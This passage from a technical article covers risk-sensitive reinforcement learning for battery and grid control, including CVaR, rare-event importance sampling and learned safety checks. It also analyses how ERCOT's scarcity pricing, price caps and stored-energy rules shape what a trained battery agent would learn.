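These figures leave out the $40 a day that selling earns. Including it, selling makes $30 a day on average but loses $160 a day over the worst 5 percent of days. Holding the reserve makes nothing on any day. An agent trained on the average would therefore sell, and one trained on the worst 5 percent would hold. The choice changes at the worst 25 percent of days, where the average loss before earnings equals the $40 that selling earns.

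Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) use an equivalent definition in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*. Written for a worst fraction α, it is:

CVaR(X) = the smallest value, over all ν, of ν + E[max(0, X − ν)] / α

X is the loss and ν is a threshold. In the example, the minimum is at ν = 0 and equals 0.002 × 5,000 / 0.05 = $200. The formula contains only an ordinary expectation, so a training algorithm can adjust ν along with the policy. Chow and colleagues use the formula to limit the CVaR of the safety cost, and they enforce the limit with a Lagrange multiplier.

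A chance constraint limits how often a loss reaches some size x:

P(X ≥ x) ≤ β

A chance constraint, such as the limit on the probability of any violation described earlier, does not depend on how far losses exceed x. If it allows a failure on 0.5 percent of days, selling every day is acceptable whether a failure costs $5,000 or $5 million, while CVaR rises in proportion to the cost.

The result also depends on the period that the designer scores. *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) applies CVaR to the total reward of an episode. If an episode of the battery example lasts a year, the worst 5 percent of years have about 2.9 failed calls on average, which cost about $14,500. This is less than the $14,600 a year earned by selling every day, so an agent scored on its worst years would have no reason to hold the reserve. *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning*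 (2026) instead scores the cost of single periods over the long run, and tests this on a small storage problem.

CVaR protects customers only if the loss it measures includes harm to them. *Battery Bidding under Price Uncertainty in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (2026) penalises the CVaR of a battery's own trading losses, to see how much price uncertainty alone, without market power, can explain how batteries bid. A score based on trading losses would not have revealed the fault at Hornsdale. *Cooperative Energy Scheduling of Multi-Microgrids Based on Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies CVaR to the cost of cutting off customers, using scenarios that combine solar output and demand.

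### Training on the worst days

The standard training method simulates a batch of episodes, keeps the worst fraction and changes the policy to do better in those episodes. If that fraction is 5 percent, the method discards 95 percent of the data, as Mead and colleagues point out.

This method can still fail to learn about the calls. In the worked example, 91 percent of 48-day batches contain no call. The worst days in these batches are those when the agent held its reserve and earned $40 less. If a batch has three or more such days, the worst 5 percent of days all have the same result and the update is zero. If it has only one or two, the update makes holding the reserve less likely.

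*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) analyses a related problem called "blindness to success". Episodes in which the agent found a better strategy fall outside the worst fraction, so training ignores them.

Mead and colleagues keep every episode but cap its total reward. They prove that maximising the average capped reward gives the same policy as maximising CVaR at the 5 percent level, provided the cap is that policy's 5th-percentile reward. For the battery, that policy is to hold, so the cap is zero. A day of selling without a call then scores zero instead of $40, so the agent no longer gains by selling.

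But the method has to estimate the cap from the current policy. If the agent already sells every day, its 5th-percentile day still earns $40. The cap would then rise towards $40, and the agent would again be rewarded for selling on ordinary days.

### Predicting the whole range of returns

Many learning algorithms use a critic, a neural network that predicts the average return, where the return is the total reward still to come after an action. Distributional reinforcement learning trains the critic to predict quantiles of the return instead. The 5 percent quantile, for example, is the value that the return falls below 5 percent of the time. To learn this quantile, training weights errors by 0.95 when the actual return is lower than predicted and by 0.05 when it is higher. Averaging the lowest quantiles gives an estimate of CVaR.

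Predicting the spread of outcomes does not by itself make an agent cautious, because ordinary quantile methods still optimise the average, as Luo and Delage (2026) note in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*. Their method combines CVaR with separate quantile predictions so that training can use every episode.

A small set of quantiles can also miss a rare loss. Ten evenly spaced quantiles are at 5, 15, 25, ..., 95 percent. If the battery sells its reserve, it is penalized only on the 0.2 percent of days when a call comes, so all ten quantiles of the day's reward are $40. Their average is therefore $40, although the true mean with a $5,000 penalty is $30.

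### Simulating more calls

Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008) change the training data in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*. Their simulator generates rare events more often than they really occur, and the algorithm multiplies each result by a weight:

weight = true probability / simulated probability

Suppose the simulator draws calls on 10 percent of the battery's days instead of 0.2 percent. A day with a call then has a weight of 0.002 / 0.1 = 0.02, and a day without one has a weight of 0.998 / 0.9, or about 1.11. With the break-even penalty of $20,000, each failed call counts as $400, so the mean loss is still $40 a day. The standard deviation falls from $893 to:

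400 × √(0.1 × 0.9) = $120

Reducing the standard error to $10 now takes (120 / 10)² = 144 days instead of about 8,000.

Without the weights, the agent would treat calls as 50 times more common than they are, and the break-even penalty would fall from $20,000 to $400. If selling earned $500 on one day and the expected harm to customers was $70, the agent would calculate that harm as $3,500 and hold its reserve. In this example, leaving out the weights has the same effect as scoring the agent on its worst 2 percent of days. That is acceptable if the reserve is an absolute duty, but it gives the wrong answer if the designer wants to balance profit against the cost of outages.

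Frank and colleagues also let the algorithm adjust how often it simulates the rare event, based on how much that event contributes to the expected reward. For the battery at the break-even penalty, the expected loss from calls equals the expected gain from ordinary days, so the algorithm would simulate calls on half of all days. In a telecommunications network linking ten cities, the algorithm raised the simulated daily probability of a link failure from about 0.9 percent to 15.5 percent.

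In a smaller test, the rare event had a probability of 1 in 1,000 per step. The method estimated rewards more accurately than ordinary temporal-difference learning, even though the latter received 2,300 times as many steps. These tests evaluated fixed policies, but *FIRE* (2022) later used the same kind of weights while an agent was still improving its policy.

### What the simulator leaves out

Frank and colleagues assume that the designer knows the true probability of the rare event, and they expect it to be hard to learn from data. Ten years of records would contain 7.3 reserve calls on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.7, so an estimate could easily be wrong by a third. If calls were twice as common as the designer believed, the correct weight would be 0.04 and the break-even penalty would be $10,000. The average loss over the worst 5 percent of days would double.

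The designer also needs control over when emergencies happen. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) calls such control unrealistic for many applications. Grid simulators often allow it, but nobody can schedule plant failures on a real grid to train a battery agent.

Neither CVaR nor extra sampling can add an emergency that the simulator never generates. For instance, if a simulated battery always has the correct droop setting, its worst days will not include a fault like Hornsdale's.

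### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

Zhang (2026) combines distributional learning with a Lagrange multiplier in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*. The agent runs a local network for 24 hours, controlling generators, batteries and voltage equipment. Its reward is the negative of operating cost, including power bought from the main grid. A single safety cost combines voltage violations and overloads, and adds a large penalty if the simulator cannot find a valid power flow.

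Several critics each predict a distribution of returns. The spread within each prediction measures inherent risk, such as that from changeable weather, and the disagreement between critics measures how unfamiliar the situation is. If two critics both predict an even chance of gaining or losing $100, they agree that the outcome is risky. If one predicts a certain gain of $100 and the other a certain loss of $100, they disagree, as they might in conditions they weren't trained on.

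The agent's policy maximises the average predicted return, so the agent does not use the inherent risk to choose its actions. Disagreement encourages it to explore during training. In operation, a conventional optimiser takes over when disagreement is strong.

Zhang first demonstrated both measures on MV Oberrhein, a realistic 20-kilovolt network with two substations. The main comparison used the IEEE European low-voltage feeder, which has 907 buses. The agent controls 102 generators, 13 batteries and other equipment on this feeder through 286 separate settings.

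Zhang's agent had a better final reward and a lower long-term safety cost than all six baselines, which were TD3, PPO, PPO-GAE, CPO-BDQN, Thompson-sampling DQN and IQN. None is an ordinary Lagrangian method such as PPO-Lagrangian, so the comparison does not test whether the distributional critics improve on a Lagrange multiplier alone. Zhang criticises constrained methods in general for handling mainly familiar random variation and not detecting when the learned controller has become unreliable.

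The agent still had some violations. Zhang varied the weights of voltage violations and overloads within the safety cost. Voltage violations are measured as fractions of normal voltage, and overloads in percentage points above the limit. Each is summed across the network.

| Voltage weight : overload weight | Voltage violations | Overloads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 : 1 | 0.0071 ± 0.0038 | 3.2 ± 2.8 |
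| 1 : 1 | 0.0046 ± 0.0027 | 5.6 ± 4.2 |
| 2 : 1 | 0.0023 ± 0.0015 | 9.1 ± 7.6 |

Agents with a higher voltage weight had fewer voltage violations and more overloads, though the results vary widely. The multiplier scales the whole safety cost, so the designer still has to choose how much each kind of violation counts. A conventional planner, run offline, had no violations and a reward of −16.53, compared with −17.58 for the agent with the weights in the first row.

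Zhang then stress-tested the agent in conditions unlike its training, including false sensor readings, demand surges, sudden losses of solar output, price spikes, and household and weather data from other sources. Zhang set the size of the synthetic disturbances directly and did not estimate how often they would occur. No test included the sudden failure of a line or a conventional generator. The London household data changed only the timing of demand, because Zhang rescaled it to the network's usual range of daily energy.

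Disagreement between critics separated unusual episodes from ordinary ones with a score of 0.986, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, while a simple statistical detector scored 0.977. Disagreement was much better than the simple detectors at identifying which unusual episodes were harmful. Its rank correlation with lost reward was 0.61, while all four simple detectors had slightly negative correlations.

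The network's safety depended heavily on the conventional optimiser. With a threshold set to miss 10 percent of harmful calibration states, the optimiser took over in 75.8 percent of test episodes and removed 94.0 percent of the agent's excess safety cost in critical states. Setting the threshold to miss 20 percent lowered those figures to 61.5 and 88.0 percent. Because the optimiser minimises cost one step at a time, it does not account for the value of saving battery energy for a later emergency.

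Disagreement among critics would not help with the reserve call in the worked example either, because critics trained on days without calls could all predict that selling is profitable.

### A learned safety check for unequal phases

*Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance* (Hussain, Farrokhabadi and Zareipour, 2026) studies a different problem: rooftop solar panels and customers can unequally load the three phases, or separate alternating currents, that usually carry power in distribution networks. "Imbalance" here means this unequal loading, not a gap between supply and demand.

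Three agents each control a soft open point, a power-electronic device that moves power between lines and phases. The reward is higher when the phases are balanced and voltages are close to normal. It includes no prices, so the agents are not market-facing.

Each agent has a main policy and a recourse policy that proposes a replacement action. A classifier scores the agents' combined action, and a score of zero or below triggers the replacements. The classifier learns from simulated results using this loss:

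loss = max(0, 1 − y × score)

Here y is 1 if the action proved safe and −1 if it caused a voltage violation. A safe action with a score of 0.2 still has a loss of 0.8, so training pushes scores away from zero and creates the "wide margin" in the method's name. The method resembles a shield, but it learns its safety rule from data and does not check the replacement before using it.

Hussain and colleagues prove that the probability of an unsafe action is at most the classifier's average loss, if the classifier would approve every replacement. They also give a limit on the share of unsafe actions that receive a high safety score, but it fails when unsafe actions are rare. If 1 action in 500 is unsafe and a classifier gives every action a score of 1, its loss is 0 for safe actions and 2 for unsafe ones, an average of 0.004. According to the formula, at most 0.2 percent of unsafe actions should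 score 1 or more, but all of them do.

The critic predicts ten quantiles, and the main policy uses their average. As in the battery example, such a critic could miss a loss that occurs on 0.2 percent of days. The agents also learn from example solutions produced by an optimal power flow program that plans a whole day.

The test network is a modified IEEE 123-bus feeder, with voltage limits of 97 and 103 percent of normal. Hussain and colleagues trained on 56 days of recorded demand and solar data and tested on another eight, divided into 3,840 three-minute dispatch instances. DDPG and TD3 are standard algorithms without constraints. RCPO uses an ordinary learned multiplier, and PID-λ adds PID control, as SAC-PID does in SafeOR-Gym.

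| Method | Average reward per step | Violation score |
|---|---|---|
| Wide-margin method | 0.957 | 0.006 |
| PID-λ | 0.933 | 0.076 |
| TD3 | 0.935 | 4.571 |
| RCPO | 0.933 | 5.103 |
| DDPG | 0.929 | 35.010 |
| Expert | 0.989 | not given |

The wide-margin method violated voltage limits in 0.05 percent of instances, or about two of the 3,840, by at most 0.4 percent of normal voltage. Hussain and colleagues also report an average total violation of 0.00235 per instance. Two instances with deviations this small could not produce that average on a network of this size, so the method's exact violation score is less certain than its lead over the others.

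The violation score multiplies the total size of violations by their average number per step. Ten violations of 0.001 therefore score ten times worse than one violation of 0.01, although their total size is the same. Because the score penalises rare, large violations less than frequent, small ones with the same total size, it is a poor measure for emergencies.

Hussain and colleagues argue that Lagrangian methods need extensive tuning, tend to oscillate and often take unsafe actions before training has finished. RCPO's results support part of this criticism, because its violations during training closely resembled those of unconstrained TD3. PID-λ's violation score was 67 times lower than RCPO's. The wide-margin method had over 91 percent fewer cumulative violations during training than PID-λ.

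How quickly the multiplier adjusts may explain some of the difference between the two Lagrangian methods, as well as the poor voltage results in PowerZooJax. RCPO's multiplier had a learning rate of 0.0001, while the corresponding setting in PID-λ was 0.005, 50 times as high. However, Hussain and colleagues chose the settings by grid search.

Rare violations give a learning agent little feedback. In *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) address this by training a critic to predict approaching violations. In its simplest form, the prediction is γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until the first violation. With γ = 0.99, a violation 10 steps away gives 0.90 and one 100 steps away gives 0.37. This could help with problems that build up gradually, such as a line approaching its limit.

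The wide-margin tests contain ordinary variation in demand and sunshine. No line, generator or soft open point fails, and training draws conditions only from within forecast ranges. An event as rare as the battery's reserve call would have a 1.6 percent chance of occurring in eight days.

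## Texas: scarcity prices and stored-energy rules for batteries

A market operator can make reserve valuable before an emergency by raising its price as supplies run low. ERCOT updates this price every five minutes, so the revenue used to train an agent in Texas would reflect part of the risk of a blackout even on days when nothing fails. How much it reflects depends on the price formula, the price cap and the rules on stored energy.

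Most of the current rules took effect on December 5, 2025, when ERCOT launched Real-Time Co-optimization plus Batteries. Every five minutes, ERCOT now decides how much of each plant's or battery's capacity to use for energy and how much to hold as reserve. Before the change, it set reserves in advance and optimised only energy in real time.

### How prices rise as reserves shrink

After ERCOT's current market design started in 2010, real-time prices stayed low even when reserves were scarce, according to ERCOT's *RTC+B Ancillary Service Demand Curve (ASDC) Issue* (2024). ERCOT responded with scarcity pricing, which raises prices as reserves fall. The current formula is in ERCOT's *Section 4*, the day-ahead chapter of its rulebook, in the version of July 10, 2026:

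reserve price = (1 − F(reserves − 3,000 MW)) × value of lost load

ERCOT considers 3,000 MW of reserves the minimum needed to avoid a system-wide failure. F is a cumulative probability distribution, so 1 − F is roughly the chance that an unexpected loss would use up all reserves above that minimum. 1 − F is not a literal probability, because ERCOT shifted the distribution and fitted the curve to past reserve levels.

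To show the shape, suppose F is a normal distribution whose mean and standard deviation are both 1,000 MW. These values are invented, but ERCOT does use $5,000 per MWh as the value of lost load.

| Reserves | Price of reserve per MW for one hour |
|---|---|
| 7,000 MW | $7 |
| 6,000 MW | $114 |
| 5,000 MW | $793 |
| 4,000 MW | $2,500 |
| Below 3,000 MW | $5,000 |

The formula works like the daily charge for missing energy in the worked example, so an agent can learn from it without experiencing a blackout.

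ERCOT splits the curve among four products that raise supply. Regulation-up follows a continuous signal, and Responsive Reserve Service (RRS) reacts to sudden changes in frequency. ERCOT Contingency Reserve Service (ECRS) must respond within ten minutes, and Non-Spinning Reserve (Non-Spin) within 30 minutes. Below 3,000 MW, the software values them at $9,052, $7,051, $5,050 and $5,000 respectively, so it gives up Non-Spin first. Sellers receive at most $5,000 for any of them. ERCOT's *Summary of Nodal Protocol Revisions* (2026) lists this limit among the rules in force from August 28, 2026, under two proposals to change ERCOT's rulebook, NPRR 1290 and NPRR 1323.

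The energy price rises too, because the software cannot hold a megawatt in reserve if it uses it for energy. If the last plant needed costs $60 per MWh and reserve is worth $793, the energy price is about $853.

### A $5,000 cap and a $35,685 outage

The real-time energy price is also capped at $5,000 per MWh before congestion, according to the *ERCOT RTC+B Market Redesign FAQ* from Yes Energy, a company that sells market data. Local prices can go higher where transmission lines are full. Sellers' offers are capped separately, at $5,000 per MWh in the day-ahead market and $2,000 per MWh in real time.

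The $5,000 is called a "value of lost load," but The Brattle Group's survey estimate is about seven times as high, at $35,685 per MWh. The Public Utility Commission of Texas adopted the survey figure on August 29, 2024, for planning studies, Utility Dive reported. If ERCOT used it in the illustrative curve above, the price at 5,000 MW of reserves would rise from $793 to about $5,660.

The two numbers are not perfectly comparable because the curve reaches its maximum while ERCOT still has 3,000 MW in reserve, so sellers can earn $5,000 in hours when no customer loses power. These extra payments make up for some of the gap. A higher cap would also increase the reward for the kind of markup that bidding agents learned in simulation.

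ERCOT lowers the price cap during a long emergency. If the energy price is at or above $5,000 for a total of 12 hours within any 24, ERCOT reduces the value of lost load in the formula to $2,000 for at least a day. An agent deciding in the twelfth hour whether to save energy for the fourteenth would compare $5,000 now with $2,000 later, although an outage later would hurt customers just as much.

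For the second trigger, ERCOT keeps a yearly total of the real-time price minus ten times the gas price, counting only periods when the difference is positive. With gas at $3 per million British thermal units, an hour at $5,000 adds $4,970, so the total passes $315,000 after about 63 such hours. Two days later, the value of lost load falls to $2,000 for the rest of the year.

The cap used to be higher. By 2020, before Winter Storm Uri in February 2021, ERCOT had drawn up design principles for the new market that set both the value of lost load and the energy price cap at $9,000.

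### How much energy a promise ties up

A battery that sells reserve must be able to sustain it for a minimum time. ERCOT proposed the current minimum durations in NPRR 1282, which the commission approved on July 31, 2025, according to ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2025). The durations took effect with the new market in December. The table ignores discharge losses.

| Product | Minimum duration | Energy needed for 100 MW | Most that a 100 MW, 200 MWh battery can sell |
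|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation-up | 30 minutes | 50 MWh | 100 MW |
| RRS | 30 minutes | 50 MWh | 100 MW |
| ECRS | 1 hour | 100 MWh | 100 MW |
| Non-Spin | 4 hours | 400 MWh | 50 MW |

NPRR 1282 cut the stored-energy requirement for ECRS from two hours to one. For regulation and RRS, it raised the requirement to 30 minutes from the 15 that ERCOT had planned for the new market. A few passages of the rulebook still gave two hours for ECRS in August 2026, when an advisory committee backed a correction, NPRR 1339. ERCOT's *TAC Report* (2026) confirms that the software already uses one hour.

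The durations strongly affect which product is most profitable for a battery. At the $5,000 cap, one hour of RRS earns $10,000 for each megawatt-hour the battery must hold, ECRS earns $5,000 and Non-Spin earns $1,250. But a battery cannot put all its power into RRS, because ERCOT limits the amount according to the battery's tested droop performance, which depends on the setting that was wrong at Hornsdale.

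The early results fit these incentives. *Real-Time Co-optimization plus Batteries* (2026), an ERCOT presentation from March published by ESIG, shows that batteries had gained a larger share of ECRS since the new market began and had lost a little of Non-Spin to coal, gas and flexible customers. The durations changed on the same day as the rest of the market, so the comparison cannot isolate their effect.

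### One scarcity hour

Suppose a battery can deliver 100 MW for one hour. The day before, its owner sold 100 MW of ECRS for 7 to 8 pm at an invented price of $20 per MW, earning $2,000. During that hour, reserves fall below 3,000 MW, and energy and ECRS both cost $5,000. A seller of reserve must either provide it in real time or buy it back at the real-time price.

| What the battery does | Energy revenue | Cost of buying back reserve | Total, including the $2,000 | Energy left |
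|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds its reserve | $0 | $0 | $2,000 | 100 MWh |
| Sells its energy | $500,000 | $500,000 | $2,000 | 0 |
| Is empty and reports it | $0 | $500,000 | −$498,000 | 0 |
| Is empty but reports a full charge, and ERCOT does not need its energy | $0 | $0 | $2,000 | 0 |
| Is empty but reports a full charge, and ERCOT dispatches it for energy | $0 | $500,000 | −$498,000 | 0 |

At the cap, the owner gains nothing by selling the promised energy and has none left for the next hour. A battery without a day-ahead commitment would earn $500,000 from selling either energy or reserve, but would still have its energy if it sold reserve.

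Below the cap, selling pays slightly more. With energy at $853 and ECRS at $793, the owner would receive $85,300 for the energy and pay $79,300 to buy back the reserve. The gain is $6,000, or $60 per MWh, which is what the energy would be worth without a shortage. In Texas, an agent that sells promised energy loses the current value of the reserve in every five-minute interval, whereas in the worked example it lost nothing until a call came.

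The owner can keep the energy for later by asking a high price for it, up to the $2,000 real-time limit. The software then uses cheaper plants for energy first and tends to leave the battery in reserve.

In the last row, the software moves the battery's capacity from reserve to energy. An empty battery has no energy to sell, so it can't recover the buy-back cost as a working battery would. The charges in Section 6 of ERCOT's rulebook for batteries that depart from their instructed output may also apply. The table leaves them out because, in December 2025, ERCOT's *RTC+B* (2025) corrected earlier notices about whether these provisions had taken effect.

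### How ERCOT checks the charge

Owners report each battery's charge continuously and submit a plan that lists its expected charge at the start of every hour. They may offer only as much reserve as the battery can sustain for the required time. In its planning studies, ERCOT sets aside energy for the promised reserve and checks whether the battery can get from each hour's planned charge to the next. If an owner plans for a 100 MW battery to go from 50 to 250 MWh in an hour, ERCOT uses the closest level the battery could reach.

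ERCOT has also tested batteries without notice. *Energy Storage Issues in the ERCOT Market*, a summary of earlier rules by the law firm Baker Botts, describes tests for ECRS and Non-Spin in which a battery had to reach its target output immediately and hold it long enough to show that it had the required charge. Such a test can expose a faulty charge reading that ERCOT would miss by monitoring only the reported charge.

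The formal compliance test in the August 2026 rulebook text is less suited to emergencies. ERCOT reports an owner to the state's Reliability Monitor if the owner's reserve falls short in more than a set share of a month's five-minute intervals, or for more than 25 minutes on at least five occasions. One failure counts as one occasion, however long it lasts. A battery that sold reserve all month and failed for six hours in a single emergency would be short in 72 of 8,640 intervals, or 0.8 percent.

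ERCOT can also exclude periods of abnormal operation and the first intervals after some forced outages from the calculation. NPRR 1339 would change the section's title from "compliance" to "monitoring" criteria and remove language from the old market, so this test may not remain after the correction.

### The dispute over stored-energy rules

ERCOT first tried to make low charge a compliance violation in NPRR 1186, a temporary measure posted in June 2023 for use until the new market was ready. ERCOT wanted to know how much energy batteries held and how much they would hold in later hours. Its board backed the proposal in October and asked for stronger penalties, which led to a second proposal, NPRR 1209.

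Battery owners objected to the rules. In a July 2023 filing, *NPRR Comments*, the developer Eolian argued that ERCOT had not shown an existing threat to reliability. Eolian also said the rules would force batteries to charge from the grid during the events in which they were supposed to help, according to Energy-Storage.news' *BESS operators oppose ERCOT's NPRR 1186 changes*. Another owner, Jupiter Power, warned of artificial scarcity.

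ERCOT presented data on batteries that had failed to meet their obligations. One critic replied that "every resource fails", including gas, nuclear and coal plants, and called it discriminatory to single out batteries. Energy-Storage.news' *Regulator quashes ERCOT state of charge rules for BESS* reported that only the oil company Shell supported ERCOT in the final round of filings.

The commission sent NPRR 1186 back on January 18, 2024, and asked ERCOT to remove the compliance paragraph. The commission worried that owners might stop offering reserve for fear of liability, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Regulatory Landscape All Eyes on Energy Storage*. ERCOT withdrew NPRR 1209. The commission approved the rest of NPRR 1186 on April 11, and it took effect on June 27, according to ERCOT's *NPRR1186*. Owners had to report more about their batteries' charge but did not face the new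 penalties.

The argument resumed in 2025 over NPRR 1282's four-hour requirement for Non-Spin. ERCOT based the requirement on how long the system had needed Non-Spin in the past and how long forecasts had underestimated demand net of wind and solar power. ERCOT used Non-Spin for more than four hours on May 13, 2022 and March 2, 2025.

Jupiter Power replied that the software awards reserve for only five minutes at a time, so a four-hour rule makes a battery hold 48 times the energy it needs for one award. The company said the rule could leave capacity unusable as solar output falls in the evening, and leave batteries too full to absorb power if a large customer suddenly disconnected. In its *NPRR Comments* (2025), the independent market monitor, Potomac Economics, welcomed the shorter ECRS requirement and proposed one hour for Non-Spin as well.

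Both sides have a point, because the right duration depends on how long the shortage lasts. Suppose batteries with 4,000 MW of power have 4,000 MWh left. They count as 4,000 MW of reserve under a one-hour rule and 1,000 MW under a four-hour rule. If the grid is short by 3,000 MW for one hour, the batteries can cover all of it, and ERCOT would have underestimated them under the four-hour rule. If the grid is short by 2,000 MW for four hours, the batteries run out after two, and ERCOT would have overestimated them under the one-hour rule.

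Five-minute awards do not solve the second case, because although the software can raise the price when the batteries run low, most of their energy is gone by then. Owners who foresee a long shortage have an incentive to save energy for it, but the $5,000 cap makes that incentive weaker than it should be.

The Texas Solar and Storage Association's *NPRR Comments* (2025) suggested, as a compromise, enforcing the charge requirements only when both the total energy in batteries and the grid's fast-responding reserves fall below set levels. This would free up stored energy on ordinary days. But a battery that was already low when enforcement began would have to charge during the shortage, the problem Eolian had raised about ERCOT's earlier proposal.

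The commission kept the four-hour requirement. Utility Dive reported that analysts at the research firm Capstone expected the commission to revisit the rule about a year after it took effect.

### Evidence from tight hours

Reserves in Texas have become less tight as batteries have spread. In *Storage in ERCOT 2024 Analysis* (2024), the industry group ACP counted 23 hours in 2023 with less than 5,000 MW of fast-responding reserve, including four below 4,000 MW. In 2024 it counted four hours below 5,000 MW, all above 4,700 MW. ACP credits batteries, but its comparison does not adjust for weather or other new plants, or show how many batteries failed to deliver.

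The grid also met a record demand of 91,134 MW on July 22, 2026, about 5,600 MW above the previous record. According to its monthly overview, ERCOT issued only two operating notices that month, neither for a shortage. One was for a geomagnetic storm and the other was for a planning study that finished late.

A few days after the record, ERCOT disclosed that it had been buying too little reserve all year. Model errors had reduced the combined requirement for ECRS and Non-Spin by about 3,700 MW on average, according to ERCOT's *Discrepancy from 2026 Ancillary Services Methodology* (2026). ERCOT had seen no reliability problems as a result. Non-Spin was cheap enough that the price curve led the software to buy more than planned, and new batteries had added spare capacity.

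This is encouraging evidence for scarcity pricing, since the curve partly corrected a mistake in a fixed requirement. But the mistake went unnoticed for months because no emergency exposed it. ERCOT kept the lower quantities for August and said it would buy more if conditions looked risky.

### What an agent would learn from Texas payments

The payment rules suggest which duties an agent could learn from revenue alone, though this is inference and not a result from trained agents.

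An agent would probably learn to keep enough charge for the reserve it has sold, because if it sells the energy, it has to buy the reserve back at a price that rises with the risk. To learn this, it needs a simulator with real-time reserve prices and enough hours of scarcity. In May 2026, ERCOT bought $17.64 million of reserve services a day ahead (ERCOT, 2026), or about $23,700 an hour for the whole grid. One 100 MW battery can earn 21 times that in an hour at the price cap, so an agent trained only on calm months would badly underestimate the value of holding energy.

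The agent would save too little energy for a long emergency because the price cap is a seventh of the estimated harm and falls further after 12 hours. A designer who wants the agent to account for the full harm could add the difference to its reward, or use a shield with a charge floor based on the forecast shortage.

An agent trained only on revenue would not learn about faults that ERCOT's software cannot detect, such as a false charge reading or a wrong droop setting. As at Hornsdale, these faults need a separate safety penalty based on physical tests.

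ERCOT has written one payment that depends directly on stored energy, for batteries hired to replace a plant the grid would otherwise have to keep open. It takes effect only once ERCOT has built the necessary systems. The hourly standby payment includes this factor:

min(1, stored energy at the start / (contracted power × hours))

A battery contracted for 100 MW over four hours that starts with 300 MWh would receive only 75 percent of its standby payment, even if ERCOT never called on it. An agent could learn from that loss the same day. But the formula uses the charge the battery reports, so a battery with a faulty sensor could still receive the full payment.
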